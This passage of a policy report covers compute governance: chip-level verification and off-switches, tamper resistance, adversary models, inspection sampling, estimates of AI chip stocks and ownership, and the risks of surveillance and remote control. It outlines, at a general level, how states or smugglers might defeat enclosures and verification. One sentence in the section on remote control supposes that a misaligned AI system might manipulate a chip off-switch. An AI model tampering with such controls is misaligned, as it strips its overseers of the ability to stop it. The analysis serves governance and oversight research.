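Governments can require these mechanisms only while they have influence over the few companies that make advanced chips. Ansari warns that this period may end before the mechanisms are ready. China's chip output is still small, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* forecasts that the American lead in AI supercomputers will last until at least 2031. A lead that long could outlast the development work, but only if that work starts soon.

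Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. On their own schedule, mechanisms built into the chip have almost no chance of meeting that date, which strengthens the case for retrofitting.

### Many chips, some cost and no agreed payer

Attestation has to work across a whole cluster before it can prove anything about a frontier training run. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that the relevant security features on GPUs didn't yet support work shared among several chips, though Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. Even with that support, a regulator would have to combine evidence from thousands of chips in many servers. O'Gara and colleagues add that developers connect their chips in different ways, so a mechanism designed for one kind of cluster may not suit another.

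According to Ansari, nobody has published a measurement of how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip by handling all its traffic. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers might tolerate extra costs of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent with strong support from leaders. Large American technology companies are expected to spend $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, so those percentages would amount to about $7 billion to $13 billion, $34 billion and $134 billion respectively.

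Aarne, Fist and Withers propose that chip companies pay for most of the development in return for access to export markets. The government would promise, for instance, not to extend export controls to new countries if a company's chips had certain security features. This would cost the public little, but the promise would motivate a company only if it expected tighter controls otherwise. The decision to allow H200 sales to China weakened that incentive for older chips, while the restrictions on Blackwell chips preserved it for newer ones. A second CNAS report, published in December 2024, also recommended direct public funding, from sources that could include the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the standards agency NIST.

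The 2025 flexHEG reports, commissioned by the British government research funder ARIA, mention a prototype that measures power from outside the chip, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were developing software to produce a trustworthy record of how a model was trained. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is already in commercial use, but only for reporting. Limiting mechanisms are less developed. Ma and colleagues noted in July 2026 that these were still largely policy proposals, and their own design has run only in simulation.

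A foreign government would also need to know that the finished chip matches the published design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys ways to check this from design through production, finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several. An open-source guarantee processor would let every party read the design, but they would still have to agree on how to check the manufactured chips.

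## Tamper resistance and adversary models

The owner of a correctly manufactured chip can still alter it later, and may keep it for years in a locked building with thousands of identical chips to practise on. Papers on compute governance often ask for "tamper-proof" hardware, but engineers use narrower terms.

### Evident, responsive and resistant

Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that somebody interfered with it, as a broken seal does. Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference as it happens and reacts, for example by erasing its secret keys. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference difficult, slow or expensive. Many devices combine these properties.

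A "tamper-proof" enclosure would be one that nobody could ever interfere with, whatever their tools, money and time. No test can establish that, because a test can only show how long a particular team with particular equipment took to get in. Petrie and colleagues call the flexHEG enclosure tamper-proof, but in the companion report Petrie and Aarne write that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available.

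The protection a chip needs depends on what its owner has promised. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to verify how chips were used in the past, because inspectors can reject the records of any opened device. Promises about future use require chips that stop working when someone tampers with them, since an owner willing to break a promise openly won't be deterred by a broken seal.

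### When the owner is the suspect

The security features on current AI chips rely on the cloud provider to help protect its machines with guards, locks and cameras. Under a rule about compute, the provider employing those guards may be the party suspected of breaking the rule.

Ansari reports that sophisticated physical attacks are generally out of scope for confidential computing, which isolates a customer's work from the rest of the machine. Enclosures and secure boot also have limits against an attacker with unlimited time, according to an abstract for a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas. O'Gara and colleagues think anti-tamper measures for AI chips may have to be unusually reliable, because secretly escaping the rules could bring large economic or military advantages.

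A security claim needs an adversary model, a description of who might attack and with what access, skill and money. The main classes of attack are exploiting firmware flaws, fault injection (disturbing a chip to cause an error), side-channel analysis (inferring secrets from signals such as power use), physically altering the circuits, inserting backdoors during design or manufacture, and stealing the keys that authorise chips.

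### One sealed counter and three owners

Suppose a sealed device counts a chip's operations and signs the total, and inspectors examine a random sample of these devices.

Petrie and Aarne call an adversary covert if it cheats only when it expects to avoid detection. A company with a reputation to lose is one example. It has to limit knowledge of the cheating to a few trusted employees, because anyone who knows could report it. This offers some protection but no guarantee, since dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the technical changes that let its cars wrongly pass emissions tests. A good seal and a real chance of inspection may be enough against such a company.

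Smuggling networks never let inspectors in, so nobody checks the seal for tampering or reads the counter. The device constrains smugglers only if it is hard to remove and the chip stops working without a renewed licence. Ansari expects well-resourced smuggling groups to be capable of some physical attacks, but not on an industrial scale.

A state that pretends to comply with an agreement while secretly attacking a device could assign hundreds of specialists to the attack, and it may have helped design or make the device. Inspections still constrain it during this period. Once it openly abandons the agreement, it could assign thousands of people and attack its chips one by one.

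Ansari thinks altering thousands of chips individually is economically implausible, even for a state, and worries more about a backdoor in a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne are less confident. They think the plausibility of altering chips individually depends on the equipment available, the success rate, and the time and money each chip takes, and they say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

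### Two threat models from 2025

The designs for flexible guarantees and embedded off-switches share an author but prepare for somewhat different attackers.

| | Flexible guarantees (Petrie and Aarne) | Embedded off-switches (Petrie) |
|---|---|---|
| Main adversary | A company or state cheating secretly, or a state openly breaking a treaty, depending on the use | A secret non-state project with about $1 billion |
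| Hardest case | Thousands of state specialists | A state openly unlocking chips it holds |
| Scale of a serious breach | One device for stealing data, thousands or millions for escaping a licence | Unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips |
| Main physical defence | An enclosure around the chip | Thousands of blocks spread across the chip |

Petrie's figures give a rough estimate of how expensive security has to make an attack. An attacker who spends $1 billion to unlock 10,000 chips pays $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of an H100, which is about $30,000. If the same sum unlocks 100,000 chips, the cost falls to $10,000 per chip. Because the cost of one-time research is spread over more chips as the fleet grows, the design has to make the attacker repeat most of the work on every chip.

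The limit of 10,000 chips still allows a lot of computing. At the speed and utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 39 days, so a mechanism that met Petrie's goal could fail to enforce a treaty with a low cap.

### Enclosures, seals and cameras

One kind of tamper-responsive enclosure has a conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sets off the tamper response. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices could also send frequent "all OK" signals, so that inspectors can investigate any device that stops sending them.

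A physically unclonable function produces a secret key from tiny physical irregularities that nobody can reproduce. If the irregularities are in the enclosure's wall, breaking the wall destroys the key, even without a battery. But generating the key can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure may need active sensors too.

Seals and cameras are simpler, and most data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without detection. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining the chips' signed statements with tamper-evident cameras and access logs, which would let an outsider check the building as well as the software.

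AI chips are hard to seal in tamper-resistant enclosures because they get so hot. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and air or liquid has to carry that heat through the enclosure or away from its surface. Sealing the chips also complicates repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to hardware. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips could have up to 11 hardware interruptions a year. Many might need only a restart, but each repair inside the rack would mean breaking the seal. Smaller enclosures reduce this problem but have to fit each chip design more closely. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the problem of making such protection compatible with AI chips at an acceptable cost and scale.

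### What FIPS 140 certification covers

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, which store keys and encrypt data. Certification assesses, among other things, how well a module's enclosure responds to tampering. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, level 4, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how the defences work, so the absence of known attacks is only moderate evidence of their strength.

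A certificate for a cryptographic module doesn't show that the same enclosure would protect a 1,200-watt AI chip, that a compute counter gives the right total, or that a state laboratory couldn't break into the device. Certified products also fail. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

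O'Gara and colleagues suggest new standards for AI hardware, modelled on FIPS, with routine audits. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for buyers' contracts to specify tamper protection before the chip's final design goes to the factory, which could create demand for such protection.

### Whether chips can be hardened enough

Petrie argues that off-switches reverse the usual advantage of attackers, because attackers would have to defeat every security block without damaging the chip. If an attacker defeats each block with 99.9 per cent reliability and the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks is about 1 in 22,000. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Petrie says attackers would have to defeat "the majority" of the blocks, which would be a much weaker claim.

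However, the attempts may not be independent. Blocks with the same design have the same flaws, so a method that always works on one block could work on all of them. A stolen signing key would unlock every block that relied on it. Petrie proposes mixing several designs, including some without cryptography, and requiring several parties to approve each licence. This would help, but auditors would have more designs to check. Ansari also pointed out that nobody had manufactured either the off-switches or the flexHEG design, or tested them against physical attacks.

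### Checking from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues think on-chip verification is especially hard to secure because the same chip does the AI work and produces the evidence about it. Better security can make the chip slower or delay its release, and chip companies mainly compete on performance. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the sale, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Rival states may also distrust whoever designed or made the chips.

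The evidence on existing security features is mixed. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies, but that count partly reflects how hard people looked. iPhones have become much harder to break into than they were in the early 2010s.

Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices, such as power sensors and network taps that record data passing between chips. Engineers could design these devices for security alone and add some to existing chips, and both sides could examine them. But anyone measuring a chip from outside has to infer what it is doing, so a small amount of undeclared work could go unnoticed. Reducing that amount might take one device per chip, or millions in total, and the most informative network taps would require changes to the hardware next to the chip. Baker and colleagues concede that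 dedicated security devices have a poor record too.

Off-chip sensors also can't detect chips at a site that nobody knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, for example, doesn't cover undeclared compute. Baker and colleagues have doubts about on-chip security, but they would still use on-chip methods alongside off-chip methods, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

### Whether evidence and inspection are enough

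Ansari accepts that some attacks will succeed, and aims to make evasion cost companies and smugglers more than compliance and to ensure that a state attacking its own chips leaves evidence. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material.

Petrie and Aarne also want most actors to lose more than they gain by cheating. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying its surprise inspections made violations less worthwhile. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Nuclear safeguards support the argument better.

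Inspection works only if inspectors can reach the chips, recognise tampering and report it in time. They can't reach smuggled chips. If a whole production run has the same backdoor, inspectors can't find it by comparing the chips with each other, so they would have to compare samples with the approved design. An annual inspection could come long after a 39-day training run had produced a model that anyone could copy.

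The forum post *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* argues that spot checks at a guarded site would require less advanced engineering, but that this approach depends on serious consequences when someone discovers a breach. If governments are unwilling to impose those consequences, better seals won't solve the problem.

### Trials, costs and inspection rates

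Public red-team trials would provide much-needed data for these arguments. Independent teams would attack real devices with a stated budget, then publish how long each attack took, what it cost and whether it left marks. Chip companies now rarely offer more than $100,000 for a serious hardware flaw, according to Baker and colleagues, which is a ten-thousandth of the budget of Petrie's adversary. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods into a tamper-evident enclosure for AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years, so trials of enclosures need not wait for new chips.

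Agreed standards would let governments compare test results, including false alarm rates. If 1 per cent of enclosures wrongly detected tampering each year and destroyed their chips, the owner of 20,000 H100s would lose 200 a year, worth about $6 million. An enclosure that only records a suspected breach would avoid that loss but would not stop a smuggler.

Trials would also show how many chips inspectors need to check. The sampling figures for Shavit's scheme assumed that inspectors recognise every violation they examine. If they notice an altered chip only with probability d, and a share f of a large fleet has been altered, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

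P = 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, the sample sizes are as follows:

| Share of chips altered | Inspector always notices | Notices half the time | Notices one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

In a fleet of a million H100s, 10,000 altered chips are 1 per cent of the total. Inspectors would need to examine about eight chips a day to check 299 before the altered chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If only 1,000 chips were altered, inspectors would need to check ten times as many, but the run would take ten times as long, so the daily rate would stay the same. The rate would rise to about 77 a day if the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, or if the seals revealed tampering only one time in ten.

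Eight inspections a day seems manageable for a fleet of that size. If 0.5 per cent of untouched enclosures looked suspicious, inspectors would raise about 15 false alarms a year. But the calculation assumes that inspectors can choose from every chip in the fleet. If the rules let owners write off 1 per cent of their chips as lost without explanation, owners could write off all 10,000 altered chips, and nobody would inspect them.

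## Gaps in public data on compute

Inspectors need a complete list of AI chips to pick them at random, and no public list exists. Outsiders must estimate how many AI chips there are, who owns them, where they are and what they do, using different evidence for each question. Many of the estimates come from one research institute, Epoch AI, so a mistake in its methods can affect much of what others write about compute.

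### Counting chips from revenue

Chip companies rarely say how many AI chips they have sold, but Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI chips and servers every quarter. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by splitting that revenue among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and then dividing each part by an average price taken from press and analyst reports. It uses similar or rougher methods for Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon.

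Epoch AI's *Methodology* for these estimates checks the Nvidia figures against a statement by Jensen Huang that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation and 3 million of the Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, and the combined total was only about 2 per cent too low because the two errors nearly cancelled out. The Hopper comparison isn't a fully independent test, though. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the model gave more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed after the institute fixed a programming error in January 2026, so the institute raised its price assumptions slightly to compensate.

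In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, most 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon, and in March 2026 it cut its estimate for one Amazon chip, Trainium2, from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking account of Amazon's own figures. An estimate can also be nearly right about the number of chips but wrong about their computing power. A revision in January raised the estimated number of Google's chips by 5 per cent but their estimated computing power by 36 per cent, because Epoch AI assumed that Google had switched to faster models sooner than previously thought.

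Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and by May 2026 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put it at about 20 million. These totals count chips that sellers have delivered, including some that are not installed until weeks or months later. They also go out of date quickly, because the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

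### From sales to owners

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI compute by dividing each chip seller's sales among its customers. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This combined share is fairly reliable because Nvidia has commented on how much of its revenue comes from the largest cloud companies.

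The rest is harder to divide by owner. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on ownership describes a large "Other" group that includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, which may not be the company that will use them. In these data, "China" means companies based in China, and smuggled chips have a separate category.

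Ownership doesn't reveal location or use. If Microsoft owned a chip in Malaysia and rented it to OpenAI, the chip would count as Microsoft's.

### Data centres from above

To find out where chips are, Epoch AI looks for the data centers that house them. It starts from news reports and company announcements, then searches satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that cooling equipment indicates a site's power use because it has to remove the heat the computers give off. At a Google site in Omaha, for example, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

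The number of chips follows from the power:

chips = power for computing equipment / (power per chip × 1.74)

Multiplying a chip's power by 1.74 accounts for the other electronics in the servers and the network. A site with 100 megawatts for computing equipment would therefore hold about 48,000 B200 chips at 1,200 watts each. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real number could easily be as low as 34,000 or as high as 67,000.

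Researchers often have to guess the type of chip too, which can greatly affect their estimates of computing power. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment and the computing power of 818,000 H100s. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 946 megawatts but the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a larger error. For one Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model can't be used on them.

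Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. The database is missing many sites below 100 megawatts. Its coverage is best in the United States, where local governments often put permits online.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* used company announcements, existing lists and web searches to collect about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. It includes about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's, and probably covers governments better than companies. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset and China 15 per cent. If the dataset covers 15 per cent of world capacity, then based on those figures alone, the American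 share of the world total could be between 11 and 96 per cent, depending on where the missing systems are. Pilz and colleagues think the real distribution is close to what they found because it agrees with other data. But they can't tell whether China's apparent rise to 40 per cent in early 2022 really happened.

The size of the American lead also depends on the number format. In 16-bit operations, the American systems in the dataset have 4.8 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. In H100-equivalents, which take faster 8-bit operations into account, the ratio is 7.7.

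Studies of public cloud regions by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu and by the OECD use what cloud companies say they offer in each location. This shows where customers can rent AI chips, but not how many chips are in each country.

### Who uses the chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presented estimates of the compute available to five American developers at the end of 2025, whether they owned or rented it:

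| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its total capacity over time. It reported a rise from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says the estimates involve some guesswork and don't yet cover Chinese developers.

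The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the world's stock at the time. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs advertising and recommendation systems, but Epoch AI can't say which of these uses is largest.

Even less information is public about how each developer divides its compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development (including training) and serving users. In 2024, it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute because they were listing shares in Hong Kong.

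### The disappearing training totals

In 2020, outsiders could calculate GPT-3's training compute from what OpenAI had published. By 2024, Gupta and colleagues found, developers had not disclosed a figure for most well-known commercial models, and the available totals for closed models were third-party estimates. Gupta and colleagues say that exact totals are available for open models by definition, but developers can publish a model's weights without revealing how much compute went into them, and the paper's own table notes that Mistral had not disclosed its training details.

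The hardware behind open models is often unclear too. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose documents recorded training on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to press reports, DeepSeek has also used Ascend chips, but its documents don't mention them.

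Epoch AI's model database covers more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950. Its undated overview lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the model with the largest known training run. In October 2026, there was no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released that year, and none seems to have appeared by early December. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the same year, does have an estimate. Epoch AI has tested GPT-6 Astra and ranks it first on its capabilities index, so outsiders know far more about the model's capabilities than about its training compute.

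### How many models pass a threshold

The missing totals make it impossible to count the models above a compute threshold. Even the older estimates leave room for doubt. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the closed models with published estimates compare with the thresholds as follows:

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | Possibly | No |
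| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Probably | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Possibly |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Possibly |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Four to six of these models exceed the EU's threshold, and one to three exceed California's. The closed models of 2026 have no central estimate, so the forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 will be hard to check.

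Chip data can't fill the gap. If OpenAI devoted half of its end-2025 capacity to research and development, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four and a half days at the speed and utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume. They could complete about 80 training runs of that size in a year. The real number must be far lower, but the estimate of OpenAI's chips doesn't show how much lower.

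### How fast capabilities spread

Researchers can measure how long followers take to match a leading model without knowing how much compute anyone used. Epoch AI did this to find that open-weight models lag by four months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

A compute threshold or cap depends on how much compute followers need to match a leading model, and researchers can't measure how fast that amount falls without also knowing the leader's total. The comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Kimi K2.5 suggested that the compute needed for a capability fell about 6.5-fold in a year, but it relied on an estimate of Claude's total. The rate would be about 2-fold a year if the true total was a third of the estimate, and 22-fold if it was three times the estimate. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would come within reach of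 a 10²⁵ FLOP run after 3.3 years at the slower rate and nine months at the faster one.

### Whether export controls work

Judging export controls requires knowing at least how much compute Chinese developers can use and how much they would have had without the controls, and nobody has published either number. Smuggling makes the first uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that China had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggling added an estimated 50 per cent to that at the median, but the range runs from 22 per cent to about 120 per cent, which would more than double China's supply.

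Official trade figures offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference would buy about 90,000 chips at about $35,000 each, a typical list price for an H100 in a server. That is roughly a fifth of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in those years. Countries sometimes record the origin and destination of goods differently, so the mismatch is evidence of smuggling but not proof.

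The ownership data also leave out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Satellite work can improve estimates of the chips inside China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with a capacity of some 78,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2. But a better count still wouldn't show what China would have bought or built without the controls, which is harder to estimate.

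### What official reports make public

The EU AI Act gives the AI Office access to training compute totals but doesn't require anyone to publish them, though providers must publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 52, the Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A complete list would help considerably in estimating how many models exceed a compute threshold, but it wouldn't give an exact count because it could include some models below the threshold and omit some above it. It also wouldn't help measure how fast capabilities spread.

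The most useful public figures come from disclosures required by laws unrelated to AI. Rules for listed companies led MiniMax to report its compute spending and make Nvidia report its revenue, while air-quality rules make data-centre owners state how many diesel generators they have. These sources could become less useful if companies stopped breaking down their revenue or local governments stopped putting permits online.

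### How much to disclose

More public data would help answer some of these questions, but Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the risks of compute governance. A developer's rivals would like to know how much compute it used for a successful model, especially if they could combine that figure with the model's size. A government may not want to reveal how much compute its military or intelligence agencies have.

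These reasons are weaker for some figures than for others. Keeping a large data centre's location secret protects little once satellites have photographed it, but details of who uses the building and how they guard it are still worth protecting. OpenAI published its total power capacity, so it evidently thought the benefits outweighed any harm, though a company-wide total reveals less than the figure for a single model.

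Most of these questions can be answered without exact figures. Regulators could publish each model's training compute as a range, such as 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps six months after release. If 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ were boundaries between ranges, anyone could count the models above either threshold. In the comparison of Claude and Kimi, a range of that width for Claude would narrow the estimate of the yearly fall in compute from 2–22-fold to roughly 4–12-fold. A rival would probably learn little more from the range than it could already guess from the model's price, speed and test scores.

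## Risks created by compute governance

Many compute governance schemes would give somebody customers' records, the location of every chip or the power to stop one. Sastry and colleagues concede in section 5 of their report that governments could use compute governance to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". They cite 2023 critiques by Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard on privacy and centralised control, and Thierer again on economic costs. An objection to one mechanism may not apply to another. For example, a power meter can't switch anything off, and an off-switch need not reveal what a chip is computing.

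### Surveillance

People use computers for almost everything, so records of their computing can reveal their health, politics or finances. Compute governance involves collecting more of these records. Sastry and colleagues reply that their mechanisms mostly target companies that develop models. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

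Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing. If so, regulators who start with AI compute can later extend their rules to other computing. The production figures are a good answer for now, because AI chips are still easy to tell apart from other chips. But Sastry and colleagues accept that somebody might one day train models by linking many gaming GPUs, and say governments may then need to rely more on other tools. A government that already had a monitoring system might prefer to extend it instead.

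Exempting small machines from monitoring doesn't protect ordinary people's privacy, because their chatbot conversations and medical records may be processed on very large clusters. The risk depends on what the monitor collects. A building's power meter reveals almost nothing about any one person, and the chip counters that Rahman and Tajdari used contain no customer data, but a log of individual requests could reveal a great deal. Privacy is therefore a weak objection to metering but a strong one to detailed monitoring of inference.

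### Leaks of commercial and strategic secrets

Giving a regulator sensitive information creates another place it could leak from. Frontier developers share some of the details a regulator might want with only a few of their employees. If the total compute used to train a model leaked, a competitor or hostile government could estimate the cost of matching that model. Cloud companies also guard details of their data centres, because these could help an attacker. Sastry and colleagues add that leaks could reduce trust and intensify races between developers.

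Sharing information between governments increases the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation holding a file has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in any year. Over ten years, the chance of a leak is 18 per cent with one holder and 64 per cent with five. Some secrets matter less with time. The total compute used in a training run loses much of its value as a secret once rivals have caught up, which can take less than a year, but a building's security plan stays useful for as long as the building is in use. This is a reason for regulators to ask for compute totals and leave security plans with their owners.

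Companies can also be a security weakness, because anyone who holds chip location data is an obvious target. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, so data about many foreign sites will end up in one place. According to Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*, the company announced an independent investigation in November 2026 into reports that foreign intelligence services had targeted Jensen Huang. China called the spying accusations slander, and Huang has denied sharing sensitive company information. There is no public evidence that chip location data leaked.

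### Abuse of remote control

A regulator could misuse an off-switch, or a thief could steal the keys to it. Sastry and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might manipulate the switch. They think remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. At the H100 rental price used earlier, wrongly stopping 20,000 chips for a day would waste about $2.7 million of computing time, and stopping a million would waste about $134 million. These estimates exclude harm to anyone who relied on the chips.

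Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) rejects building such controls into chips, arguing that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip of 1993, a US National Security Agency encryption chip with a backdoor that let the government read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the backdoor made users trust the system less.

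The comparison is only partly apt, because an off-switch doesn't have to let anyone read anything. But both designs depend on a central secret, which becomes more valuable to a thief as the number of devices grows. Nvidia's firmware signing keys are already such a secret. Somebody who stole them could presumably sign an update that disabled chips, although owners would still have to install it. A compulsory off-switch would remove that last protection. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off.

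Nvidia accepts monitoring software that customers control and agree to use. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the company's location feature in late 2025 as an optional update. Within a year, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, Nvidia had announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use it. Those companies now have little way to refuse the software except by not buying from Nvidia. The software still can't stop a chip from working, so Nvidia has maintained its opposition to kill switches.

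The Chip Security Act wouldn't allow anyone to disable a chip either. However, Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to check its licence before connecting. Critics who expect tracking to lead to control can cite his plan.

### The dispute over the H20

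China raised the same fear in July 2025, when the US tracking requirement was still a bill. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain security risks in the H20 and submit evidence. Nvidia replied that evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely.

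Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the regulator's notice in English. The notice referred to serious security problems in Nvidia's chips but didn't identify a specific flaw. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature.

Under Chinese law a summons isn't normally a penalty, and Geopolitechs expected any fines to be small. Losing customers was a bigger threat to Nvidia. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. The more powerful H200 met similar resistance after President Trump approved its sale to China. According to Gândul,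 Nvidia said in a regulatory filing in August 2026 that it had sold only a small quantity in China because Beijing restricts the sales.

It's hard to say how much the tracking proposals contributed to this. China also wants to support its own chip industry, and ten days before the summons its Ministry of State Security had suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips. An accusation about a secret feature is easy to make and very hard to disprove. But the American proposals at least made the accusation more plausible. If buyers switch to chips that the United States can't track, the tracking mechanism will have reduced oversight.

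### Countries that depend on American chips

America's allies have a similar complaint. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman describes chip tracking combined with remote disabling as an enormous transfer of power to the United States. Kellerman compares it with the rumoured kill switch in the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. The jet has no such switch, but it relies on maintenance, software updates and targeting data that the United States can withhold.

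That example also weakens the objection somewhat. AI chips need firmware updates too, and owners eventually need new chips, so countries would depend on American companies even without an off-switch. But the switch would let the United States act much faster and against a single customer.

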